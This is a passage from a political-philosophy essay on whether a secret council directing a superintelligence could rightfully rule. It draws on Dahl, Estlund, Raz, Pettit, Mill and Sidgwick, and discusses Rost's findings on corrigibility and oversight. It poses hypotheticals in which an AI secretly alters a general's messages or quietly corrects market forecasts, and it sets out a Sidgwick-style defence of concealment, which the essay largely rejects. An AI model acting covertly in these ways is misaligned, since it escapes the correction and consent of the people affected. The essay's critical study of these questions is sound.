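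Dahl adds an argument from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1861 that people are safe from harm by others only to the extent that they can protect themselves. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt. Mill didn't accuse members of Parliament of deliberately sacrificing British workers, who could not vote at the time, but asked whether any member ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a workingman". Dahl finds the same neglect, and much worse, in the treatment of women, enslaved people, black Americans in the South until the 1960s and black South Africans until the 1990s. Nuclear policy leaves out still more people. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* points out that no state's electorate includes everyone its weapons could kill.

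Dahl calls both maxims practical judgements, not laws. Mill's is probably more useful against a stewardship council, because even if its defenders managed to choose exceptionally honest stewards, a dozen people would still know very little about how most others live, and those others would have no way of telling them.

### Three lessons and two closing arguments

Dahl thinks the history of the twentieth century supports this distrust. Many authoritarian regimes claimed to be the only true guardians of the common good, and he draws three lessons from them. Their record supports Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. Such regimes are also prone to terrible mistakes, because subordinates distort the information they pass to powerful rulers and nobody restrains the rulers' eccentricities. And none of them has found a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove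 those who turn out badly.

A defender might say that these were false guardians and that the comparison is unfair. Dahl anticipates this objection and accepts that the use of guardianship to excuse brutal and incompetent regimes doesn't refute the idea, since democratic ideas would also look bad if judged by their abuses. His history is still evidence about what happens when people try to put guardianship into practice.

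Dahl ends with two arguments, one about the worst case and one about the best. The first uses a "minimax" strategy, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He calls an imperfect democracy a misfortune for its people, but an imperfect authoritarian regime an abomination. All governments make mistakes, he says, but undemocratic leaders made the worst ones of the twentieth century.

Dahl's second argument compares ideal guardianship with ideal democracy, in which everyone, and not only the guardians, is free to take part in making the laws they live under. People also learn from governing themselves, including from their mistakes, and Dahl believes that guardianship would stunt their moral development just as paternalism does in private life. This is quite a change from his early work. According to Krouse, Dahl in the 1950s and early 1960s saw little value in political participation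 beyond the minimum needed to keep a polyarchy stable.

Both arguments are weaker when the stakes are very high. Minimax favours democracy only if democracy's worst outcome is the milder one. Someone who believes an openly governed superintelligence would probably end in human extinction can use the same rule to argue for a secret council, and the disagreement is then about which disasters are realistic. And people can learn only from mistakes they survive. Dahl's point about the freedom to make laws avoids both problems, but he doesn't say how much worse democracy's results would have to be to outweigh that freedom.

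### What happens when a leader dies

Economists have studied a question close to Dahl's worst-case argument, whether individual leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies. This is hard to test because leaders often lose power when the economy does badly, so a change in growth may have caused a change of leader rather than resulted from it. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

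Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, but only in autocracies. Jones and Olken estimate that among autocrats, a difference of one standard deviation in a leader's quality changes growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where a ruler faced no political parties or legislature. In their data, China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 percent a year afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year after his death. They found no detectable effect in democracies, but they had so few deaths to study that they could easily have missed a modest one.

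This supports the idea that unconstrained rule is riskier, but it doesn't show that its results are worse on average. Growth rose slightly after autocrats died and fell slightly after democratic leaders died, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jones and Olken also tested a simple version of Acton's maxim. If power gradually corrupts, growth should recover more after the death of a leader who had ruled for a long time. They found no such pattern, although growth is a poor measure of corruption because a ruler can steal a great deal from a growing economy.

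Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to test whether autocrats tend to raise or lower growth. They counted autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast or unusually slowly. Fast growth was about as common as chance would predict, while slow growth was significantly more common than that. The successful autocrats mostly seemed to benefit from growth that had started before they took power, whereas growth fell when the bad ones arrived. For example, under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, income per person fell by half or more, and he built up a fortune of around five billion dollars. If these results are right, gambling on an autocrat risks economic harm with little chance of benefit, which further strengthens Dahl's argument.

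Not all the evidence supports him. In *Leader value added*, Easterly and Pennings (2025) show that average growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless as a measure of that leader's contribution. After correcting for this, they can identify only a few leaders as clearly good or bad for growth, and non-democratic leaders are not much more likely than democratic ones to be among them. This makes stories about individual autocrats, good or bad, much less persuasive. It doesn't directly contradict Jones and Olken, who tested whether leaders matter as a group and not which ones do, but it is a reason to be less confident in their conclusion.

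European monarchs are a closer match for guardians than modern dictators are, because they usually ruled for life and their subjects had no legal way to remove them. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied monarchs from the tenth century to the eighteenth. Royal families intermarried so much that inbreeding affected their heirs' abilities, so rulers varied in ability for reasons that had little to do with how well their countries were doing. According to *Do Leaders Matter?* (2021), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version, the data covered 331 monarchs in 13 states. A ruler one standard deviation more able improved a state's performance by 0.7 standard deviations, though the measure of performance is subjective. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that the ruler's ability no longer made a difference where a parliament checked the monarch's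 power.

So constraints protected countries from incompetent kings but also limited what countries gained from brilliant ones. A defender of the council would say this is the loss to avoid, if the council can pick the brilliant ones. Dahl would say that nobody has ever known how to do that reliably. On balance, the studies give moderate support to his first closing argument, but they measure growth and state performance, and Dahl has much worse things than slow growth in mind when he calls authoritarian rule abominable.

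### Shaveko's objections and a reply

Shaveko, who defends rule by competent elites, divides Dahl's critique into three claims and rejects each of them. The first is that no elite knows more about morality than the people do. Shaveko takes Dahl to mean that there are no objective moral truths. He replies that even if there were none, it would not follow that everyone should have an equal say. If there are knowable moral truths, he argues, some people are probably better at finding them, as in any other field. Moral philosophers, for instance, usually give more careful arguments than people who have never studied the subject. He thinks election campaigns don't help voters much with moral questions, because politicians mostly compete over image and competence and avoid difficult questions of value.

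Dahl doesn't need to deny that moral truths exist. In *On Democracy*, he says only that ethical judgements aren't scientific in the usual sense, and that no adults are so definitely better qualified than others that they should have "complete and final authority over the government". Somebody can be a better moral philosopher than most people without being better by enough to justify that authority. Shaveko wants philosophers to question citizens as Socrates did and work out what citizens would think if they were better informed, rather than impose their own views. Dahl could accept this, since he quotes with approval the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top".

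The second claim is that no elite will act on what it knows unless the people control it. Shaveko answers that even if rulers need to be controlled, the people don't have to do it. States could set strict moral requirements for office, as they already do for judges, in addition to the separation of powers he recommends. Voters may be selfish too, and wide support doesn't make their decisions fairer. In an example he borrows from the legal philosopher Carlos Nino, the residents of an apartment building all vote to make the one on the ground floor pay for repairing the lift, with only that resident not voting for it.

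Mill provides the best reply to this. Parts of an elite that watch each other will mostly protect the interests represented among them. Parliament in 1861 had plenty of internal rivalry and still neglected workers. Nino's example shows that a majority can be unjust, but taking away everyone's vote wouldn't help the ground-floor resident and would put the rest of the building in a similar position. Shaveko concedes that a separation of powers does not insure against a conspiracy of all the elites. He thinks that giving people more political rights would reduce this risk but increase the risk of incompetent government, and that a state has to balance the two.

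The third claim is that only the people can decide who counts as competent. Dahl compares experts to a doctor whose advice a patient is free to refuse. Shaveko replies that voters don't license doctors or certify physicists. He also borrows the argument that even if we can't identify the wisest 0.1 percent of people, we can identify the most ignorant 10 or 20 percent and leave them out.

He is right that voters don't need to certify every expert. But medical boards hold delegated authority, because a legislature can change the laws they work under, and most patients can still refuse treatment. Guardians could override a refusal by force. Excluding the most ignorant fifth of voters would leave the other four-fifths in charge, which is epistocracy and far from rule by a small council.

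These replies don't answer Shaveko's best point, that a vote gives people little control if they can't tell a good official from a well-marketed one. Dahl shared this worry and proposed panels of randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue closely. But the problem is a reason to improve democratic control, and it counts even more heavily against a secret council, whose members the public can't observe at all.

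### Which steps depend on human limits

Dahl wrote about human guardians, and parts of his argument depend on human weaknesses that a superintelligence might not have. Other parts would apply even to a flawless ruler.

| Step in the argument | Does it rest on human limits? |
|---|---|
| Experts know one field and are ignorant of others | Yes. One system could master many fields |
| Experts rely on untested assumptions | Mostly. A better reasoner would make fewer such mistakes, but nobody can test every assumption in advance |
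| People judge risks inconsistently | Yes |
| No fact settles how much risk to accept or how to weigh conflicting ends | No |
| Specialists have no special moral skill | Disputed. It depends on whether moral truths exist and whether greater intelligence helps to find them |
| Power corrupts | Yes for human stewards. Nobody knows whether it holds for an AI system |
| Rulers neglect people who have no voice | Partly. A system might understand everyone's interests, but they could not make it act on them |
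| The people cannot take alienated authority back | No |
| Imperfect guardianship is worse than imperfect democracy | Partly. The evidence comes from human rulers, but the danger of having no remedy does not |
| Under ideal guardianship, only the guardians make the laws | No |

How much of Dahl's critique applies depends on the kind of council. Nearly everything he says about moral understanding and virtue applies to a directing council, and the superintelligence gives that council's members far more power than any ruler Acton had in mind held. It may also weaken one of the few restraints on past tyrants, which was their need for many other people to carry out their orders.

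With an informed council, the stewards' greed and ignorance matter much less. A defender could then set aside most of the steps that depend on human limits, if there is good reason to believe the system lacks them. Dahl's case would then rest on the steps marked "No". These imply that even a wise and incorruptible system would be choosing risks for people who might reasonably choose differently and who could not take back its authority. The stewards could not take it back either, and they would have no more say than anyone else in making the laws.

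## Whether superior knowledge gives a right to rule

A defender of guardianship can accept almost everything Dahl said about human rulers and still think he was wrong about a superintelligence. It might have the knowledge that no human guardian has shown and, if its makers trained it well, something like the virtue too. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the deeper case against guardianship would then have to succeed without relying on the guardian's lack of knowledge or virtue.

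In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2024) argues that better data and faster computers would not let AI take over the properly political part of politics, because machines and people decide in very different ways and people are at their best there. But it would be unwise to rest the case against guardians on a prediction about what no machine will ever do. The argument here therefore assumes that the system is competent about ends as well as means.

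### Whether the system's competence passes to the stewards

Nine stewards might ask their system how to respond to a new epidemic. It can tell them what each policy would do and recommend one. If they always follow its recommendation, their decisions are as good as its own, but then the system is ruling and the stewards are only relaying its decisions. If they sometimes overrule it, they need to be able to tell when it is wrong, and they can't get that ability from the system.

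Peter (2019) holds in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* that an authority whose claim rests on expertise must either have the expertise or be ready to defer to it. Reaching the right answer by chance is not enough. In her example, a flight attendant panics during an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get the passengers out. The passengers do well to obey, but the attendant has no legitimate authority. A steward who overrules the system and is right only by luck likewise lacks legitimate authority, even if people do well to obey.

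Stewards might also become wiser than anyone else alive by talking with the system for ten years. But other people could have learned the same things if the stewards had let them talk to it, so this advantage would exist only because of the secrecy it is supposed to justify.

For an informed council the question hardly arises, since its members don't rule.

### Expert and boss

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this puts them in charge. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means the moral power to put people under an obligation by commanding them, and by legitimacy the moral permission to issue and enforce commands. His argument runs roughly as follows:

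1. Some political decisions are better than others, and some people know better than others which ones they are.
2. Knowing what should be done does not by itself give anyone authority or legitimacy.
3. A justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every qualified point of view, meaning every view except those, such as crazy or vicious ones, whose objections carry no moral weight.
4. Any claim that certain people are wise enough to rule the rest will meet objections from some qualified point of view.
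5. So nobody may rule on the strength of such a claim, even if it is true.

The first premise already grants that experts exist, so making the expert far better doesn't refute the argument. On the second premise, Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will directly, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with Bryan Caplan, Estlund adds that if being correct were enough to justify rule, a sufficiently powerful group would only have to decide for itself that it was correct, as a secret council would.

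The fourth premise is the most vulnerable to a superintelligence. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), defends it against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Education may make people wiser, but the educated may also share some trait that makes them govern worse. Even if one corrected for race, class and sex by choosing a representative sample of educated people, someone could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure. Estlund imagines, for instance, that educated people are more sexually frustrated and so govern too puritanically.

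If a superintelligence had made correct predictions in public for years, it might become unreasonable to deny its technical superiority, but people could still reasonably suspect that its values had picked up some bias from the company or country that trained it. It is easier to object to the stewards, because nine people with the right connections or security clearances are bound to be unrepresentative, and demographic correction can't do much in a group that small.

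The recent paper *Are there demographic objections to democracy?* challenges this way of arguing by contending that the same suspicions count against certain reforms within an entirely democratic system. If so, the mere possibility of hidden bias can't be decisive, or people could never change their institutions. But a reform that voters can study and repeal needs less assurance than a council they can't remove.

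Caplan attacks the third premise in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that a requirement of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund defends democracy by comparing it to a jury trial, not by appealing to numbers. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth. He thinks democracy can also do better than chance, without ranking citizens by wisdom. But Caplan is right that the argument depends heavily on the acceptability requirement. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund says he assumes, without arguing for it, that people may reasonably reject a true claim to moral expertise.

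### How large the gap would have to be

Aristotle would have let a person of surpassing wisdom rule. He thought it would be ridiculous for others to claim authority if consulting them could only make that person's decisions worse. A superintelligence fits the description of such a ruler better than any human does.

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) considers a right against "asymmetrical subjection", which means being under the legal power of people over whom one doesn't have the same power. Such a right might have an exception for differences in competence. Adults may overrule young children for their own good, and children can't vote, apparently because they are not yet competent enough. If that justifies those arrangements, perhaps a large enough difference in competence can justify epistocracy, or rule by the wise. Voting also affects other people, so a citizen's claim to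 make mistakes with a vote is weaker than the claim to make mistakes about one's own life. Estlund concludes that defenders of democracy have to answer this challenge, but he doesn't conclude that epistocracy is justified.

His own account of the exception contains part of an answer. A gap in competence alone probably does not justify overruling someone, since nobody may take over a competent adult's affairs merely because they would manage them better. The person being overruled must also fall below some threshold of competence. A superintelligence greatly widens the gap, but it does not make any adult less competent than before.

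The threshold may depend on the task, though. A good driver may be unfit to fly a plane, and citizens who are able to choose a school policy may be unable to judge a defence against weapons that no human could have designed. The exception therefore looks most plausible for a narrow set of technical emergencies. Even then, parents are a poor model for a secret council, because their authority ends when the child grows up, and until then teachers, doctors and courts can see what they do and sometimes intervene.

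Estlund's idea of normative consent faces a related challenge. In *Democratic Authority*, he suggests that people can be under an authority they never agreed to if refusing it would have been morally wrong. He thinks citizens would be wrong to refuse democracy, because a just system of laws is so important. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* replies that the same reasoning would bind people to whatever procedure best solves the relevant moral problems, which may not be democracy. A guardian superintelligence would be an obvious candidate. But to meet Estlund's requirement of acceptability, the thesis turns to schemes that reduce the power of the ignorant without increasing the power of experts. A council does the opposite by raising nine people or one machine above everyone else.

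### Raz and the service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. People already have reason not to poison their children, for example, so they do well to follow a competent agency's limits on lead in paint, even if they don't understand the toxicology. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, which would exclude, say, the choice of a spouse.

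The best philosophical support for a guardian superintelligence is probably the view that an authority is legitimate if its directives reliably help people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, a superintelligence that met that condition would have a right to rule.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that expertise only qualifies someone to give advice. Someone may know exactly how you should save for retirement, and you may be foolish to ignore them, but they can't order you to save. Peter reports that Raz agreed that expertise contributes to authority only in combination with something else, such as a need for coordination. In Peter's example, drivers have good reason to keep to the same side of the road, but they can't act on it until somebody settles which side. An authority that settles it gives them an obligation, whereas an adviser would give them only information.

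A superintelligence might gain real authority over coordination problems. If several countries wanted to stop an arms race but none dared to stop first, a trusted system could set the date and terms. Peter thinks that expertise usually can't settle political questions, because issues such as abortion and climate change involve facts and values that people reasonably dispute. Legitimacy then has to come from people's accountability to one another. A superintelligence would settle more of these questions than human experts can, though perhaps not much more about abortion.

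Rondel argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz can't fully explain why democratic decisions bind people, because part of the explanation is the moral quality of the procedure itself, apart from how good its results are. Rost raises a practical difficulty. On Raz's account, people must be able to judge an authority's record, even if they can't follow its reasoning. A superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people use to judge it.

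A more basic problem is that a hidden system may issue no directives at all. If it prevents a war by altering a general's messages, the general hasn't obeyed anyone or acted on his own reasons, so the service conception doesn't justify the intervention. The conception comes closer to applying when an official publicly issues orders that secretly come from the system. Citizens might then benefit as Raz describes, but they would be judging the official's record, not that of the system whose judgement they were following.

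### Pettit's objection to benevolent masters

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. An enslaved person with a kind master may live for years without interference, but remains unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Applied to a guardian, the argument has four steps:

1. A person is dominated in a choice to the extent that someone else has a power to interfere in it that the person does not control.
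2. A government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it.
3. A guardian could interfere in almost any choice, and its subjects would have no share in controlling it.
4. So a guardian dominates its subjects even if it is wise and kind and never interferes.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses Pettit's requirement of equally shared control to argue against proposals to replace voting with AI. It adds that language models aren't morally responsible for what they produce, so people couldn't hold them accountable as they can a judge or an elected official.

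Estlund doubts that this kind of power is always objectionable. A citizen who loses a vote must obey a law made by other people, whom no citizen individually controls. Pettit denies that this is domination. Estlund thinks it may be, but that it is tolerable when everyone is subject to everyone else. A stewardship council would fail Estlund's standard as well as Pettit's, since the public has no power over the stewards or the system.

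The objection may also apply to a superintelligence that is governed openly, which would dominate people too. According to Rost, a system vastly more capable than its overseers has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere regardless of its constitution, because a legal power to override it has little effect if nobody could use it. If so, Pettit's argument would be a reason not to build a superintelligence, and would count less against hiding one. But domination comes in degrees, and a directing council adds domination by nine people, a kind that people have long known how to reduce with elections, courts and limited terms.

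### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, argues that a government must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. People are biased towards their own interests and understand other people's lives poorly, so citizens have good reason not to simply trust a ruler to be fair. An equal vote publicly acknowledges that each person's interests count as much as anyone else's.

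A superintelligence might be unbiased and understand everyone's interests perfectly well. That would address the worry about unfair treatment, but it would not meet the requirement that people be able to recognise fair treatment. If the system were open, people might be able to do this partly by comparing results, such as whether life expectancy had risen in poor regions as well as rich ones. With a hidden system, they would see the results but not know that anyone had chosen them.

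The obvious reply is that visible equality isn't worth having if it leads to worse and less just decisions. Estlund raises this objection to egalitarian defences of democracy in general, including his own. If rule by a guardian would save millions of children from malaria, it is hard to tell their parents that an equal vote matters more. But to use this comparison, the council's defenders must show that the benefit requires both unequal power and secrecy.

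### Mill's good despot

Mill discussed something like a superintelligence in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He cited a common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He replied that the job would require "not merely a good monarch, but an all-seeing one", and then supposed that such a ruler existed. The result would be a person of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He argued that people who have no say in public affairs stop thinking about them and eventually care only about their private lives.

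A despot might try to prevent this by allowing a free press and public debate. Mill thought this would only postpone the problem, because public opinion would eventually oppose the despot. The despot would then have to give way and become a constitutional monarch, or suppress the opposition and become an ordinary tyrant.

A defender of the council can reply that secrecy keeps people active, since they still hold elections and argue about taxes. The value of this activity depends on how often the system interferes. If it steps in only to prevent a catastrophe, people still live with the consequences of most of their decisions and learn from them. But people whose bad budgets are all quietly corrected get practice without useful feedback, and may come to believe that bad budgets do no harm.

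Mill also allowed that a temporary dictatorship could be justified in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator used the power to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom. This might excuse a council during a short and dangerous transition, but not one that planned to stay in power. Estlund notes that Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated required that people be able to understand and accept the grounds on which others had more influence.

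### Nine people's achievement

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or together. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI. But he thinks every form of epistocracy, including this one, gives a people, as opposed to individuals, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

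Such a record might include the British campaign against the slave trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 after decades of petitions, pamphlets and sugar boycotts. If a wise machine had ordered abolition on the first day, many thousands of people would have escaped slavery. That would have been far better, though the British public would have had no part in ending the trade.

Suppose that nine stewards direct a system to end world hunger, and it succeeds by secretly improving crops and steering trade. The stewards could claim some of the credit because they chose the goal, but the achievement would belong to nine individuals and not to a people. Farmers, aid workers and voters would probably believe that they had ended hunger themselves. They would be partly right, since they did much of the work, but they couldn't know which part of the success was theirs. If the AI ruled openly,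 they could at least tell its achievements from their own.

Even the nine members of an informed council can claim little credit if the system chose the goal and carried out the plan, since they only learned of it before everyone else. They might deserve some credit if their arguments changed the system's decision.

Some objections to rule by the most knowledgeable seem weaker against an AI alone, because saying that a machine knows more than every citizen doesn't require ranking one citizen above another. A directing council brings some of those objections back, because when nine people give the machine its orders, some humans again rule others, raising the same questions about their biases and interests.

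Donahue's objection is strong against a guardian that runs schools, budgets and foreign policy, but weak against one that only prevents extinction. An extinct people achieves nothing, and most people would accept a smaller share in humanity's achievements if it prevented a great deal of suffering.

### Rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow

All these arguments are about what people can understand, contest or take part in. Rost suggests that they share an assumption nobody had needed to state, that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind. He calls this cognitive comparability. A citizen might not follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but in principle could with enough effort. If a superintelligence is useful because it can think in ways that humans can't, the assumption may no longer hold.

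Rost tests the idea on a more modest arrangement than a stewardship council. In it, a superintelligence has a publicly defined role, such as monitoring existential risks or checking that countries obey a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the role, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job, then applies six requirements, each of which he treats as necessary.

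| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions made in their name | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | The ruler explains its conduct and faces consequences | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the ruler or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is contested |
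| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and control the ruler | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The higher authority does only what lower ones cannot | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | The wider system survives if the ruler fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however people build the system and gets worse as the gap in capability grows. Subsidiarity fails because the system's success creates pressure to give it more to do. Legislatures may hand over new areas voluntarily, a crisis may justify an exception that becomes permanent, and the boundaries between areas are vague. Lazar and Pascal expect the same process, describing it in *AGI and Democracy* (2023) as an "absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". Rost thinks firm legal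 limits with independent review might help. For resilience, he suggests several systems that check each other instead of a single one that everything depends on.

He sees no similar fix for the other two structural failures. Political philosophers have not worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasoning behind it, or to contest a ruler that outperforms them at everything. The failures also reinforce each other. A central bank may keep its reasoning secret but still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, so one check can make up for another. With a superintelligence, all the checks depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate it, so they weaken together.

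Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque from reasoning that is incomprehensible. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings were opaque because the company called them a trade secret, not because nobody could understand them. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible even with full access. He concedes that if it were merely opaque, the failure of legitimacy might be an engineering problem after all.

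He may be too quick to expect a superintelligence's reasons to be incomprehensible, because an answer that is hard to find can be easy to justify. It can be very hard to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check. A superintelligence might likewise find a peace settlement by methods no human could follow and then defend it with reasons that everyone understands. The new theory is needed mainly for decisions that may have no such short justification, such as those that depend on millions of small effects over a century.

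Rost also addresses the objection that judging a superhuman system by democratic standards rigs the result. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six requirements, with central banks largely passing on accountability. This shows that the test isn't impossible to pass, but not that each requirement is necessary. Someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject legitimacy or non-domination as he defines them.

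A secret council would do worse than his example because it has no public mandate, and the public could neither suspend it nor vote on it periodically. Better engineering might make the system explain itself and accept correction, but only the stewards would hear the explanations or be able to ask for the correction, so the system would, by design, be neither accountable to nor corrigible by anyone else.

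### What follows for each kind of council

The members of a directing council have no right to rule based on superior knowledge. Most of the knowledge isn't theirs, and where they add their own judgement, they are ordinary people choosing for other ordinary people. Rost's unsolved problem is not the main one here, because the stewards and the public have the same kind of mind. The existing objections from Estlund, Pettit and Christiano apply directly. A defender could still argue that nine people should take charge during an emergency because the alternative is worse. This argument from necessity holds only while the emergency lasts, and it would be equally strong if the nine had no special knowledge.

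An informed council is harder to judge because its members don't claim to rule. The question is whether the system has a right to rule, and telling nine people about it does nothing to establish that right. They don't share control of the system, and their knowledge doesn't make its power more acceptable to anyone else. If a large enough gap in competence can ever override people's claim to govern themselves, the system could have a right to rule even without the council. Estlund leaves that possibility open, and the most plausible cases are narrow.

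A system that secretly stopped a war or a pandemic may not need a right to rule to justify what it did. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that a passer-by may seize someone who is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river. This gives the passer-by no authority over where the person walks afterwards. The same reasoning could justify the system's intervention. But Mill allows force only if there is no time to give a warning, and a council that has kept its secret for years has had plenty of time to give one.

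## Whether people can consent to a council they do not know about

The producers in Plato's ideal city at least know who their rulers are, so they can complain, try to persuade them, move to another city or revolt. People under a wholly secret stewardship council can't do any of this or consent to its rule.

David Hume argued in 1748 that most people have never agreed to their government, and that staying in a country is poor evidence of agreement. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's command because he doesn't jump into the sea. If Hume is right, lack of consent alone may not make a hidden council worse than most states. But an ordinary government can at least let its people see who rules them and argue about its decisions, as Hume's passenger can with the captain once he wakes, and a council they do not know about cannot.

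### The case for concealment

Plato recommended deceiving citizens. In the *Republic*, Socrates proposes a "noble lie", a myth that all the citizens grew inside the earth and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into everybody else. He hopes even the rulers will come to believe it. The citizens would still know that the guardians rule them, though the myth would mislead them about why.

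A less famous deception in the same book is closer to what a stewardship council would do. The rulers want the best men and women to have the most children, so they hold lotteries for partners and fix the results. People who draw badly blame their luck because only the rulers know that the pairings were chosen.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged acts by how much happiness they produce, gave concealment its best-known modern defence in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he compared lying with celibacy, since both would be disastrous if everyone practised them but can be acceptable if few people do. Society can safely permit celibacy in public because most people will want to marry anyway, but it can't safely do the same for useful lies, because people would become less reluctant to lie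 once everybody agreed that lying was permissible. Sidgwick concluded that some acts may be right only if they stay secret, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret, among an "enlightened few".

Suppose a guardian superintelligence prevents a famine by quietly correcting the forecasts that grain traders use. If governments found out, they might stop storing food and rely on the system instead. In that case, the correction would do the most good if it stayed secret. A follower of Sidgwick could approve of the correction, the stewards' silence about it, and their silence about why they think silence is permissible.

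In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's view that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. They think this also explains how people can disapprove of an act that was right.

This defence works better for single acts than for a standing council. Anyone who judges by consequences also has to count those of giving a few people permanent power to act in secret, including the bad acts that nobody will discover. The legal philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that even if only a few people are wise, the few in office may not be the wise ones.

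### Kant, Rawls and Williams

The publicity condition requires that people be able to know the principles or institutions that rule them or, in a stronger version, that they actually know them. Immanuel Kant proposed the weaker version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the plan is unjust. The test is hypothetical, so the state doesn't have to announce anything, and passing it doesn't prove that a plan is just.

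A council that hides because the public would otherwise shut it down seems to fail the test of whether it could make its principle public. But the result depends on how broadly one states the principle, and almost any plan passes if its author describes it vaguely enough. Police would ruin a raid on the mafia by announcing its date, yet the raid isn't unjust, and they can safely publish the broader rule that the dates of raids are secret. Stewards could likewise offer the principle that a few people may act in secret if nothing else will prevent a catastrophe.

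The test also favours the powerful. Kant says that a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will punish rebellion with death, because the announcement won't weaken him, whereas rebels can't announce their plans. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that nobody could resist would pass the test just because publicity couldn't harm it.

Luban suggests revising the test so that, if publicity would make a plan fail, this counts against the plan only when the cause of the failure is itself at least partly justifiable. Under this version, stewards may hide from thieves who would use the news to steal the system, because the thieves have no good reason on their side. The stewards may not hide from citizens, who would have a good reason to refuse to let nine strangers rule them.

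In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice should choose principles that everyone will actually know and know that others accept. He later argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that each citizen has a weighty interest in understanding and endorsing the justification for the constraints she lives under. Nobody can endorse a constraint they have never heard of, however good its justification. Rawls's publicity condition applies to a society's principles and basic institutions, so it does not rule out secret military operations. But a council with final authority over humanity's future would surely be a basic institution, and the condition would therefore apply to it.

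Some philosophers deny that this interest is strong enough to rule out otherwise sound reasons for using power, and a defender of the council would have to agree with them. Rawls also made the practical argument that institutions last longer if people can see that they are just. A hidden council could do without public support while it stayed secret, but it would have no such support when someone exposed it.

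The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to a society in which an elite knows the real reasons for the rules and manages everyone else. A utilitarian can reply that colonial rule was bad because it served the colonisers, and that a benevolent elite would be different. But even benevolent stewards would treat other people's opinions as something to manage, not as objections they had to answer. The council would also be hidden, whereas colonial subjects knew they had a governor. Luban thinks "conspiratorial utilitarianism" is a better name once the elite also hides that it is hiding something.

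### Secrets the public has agreed to

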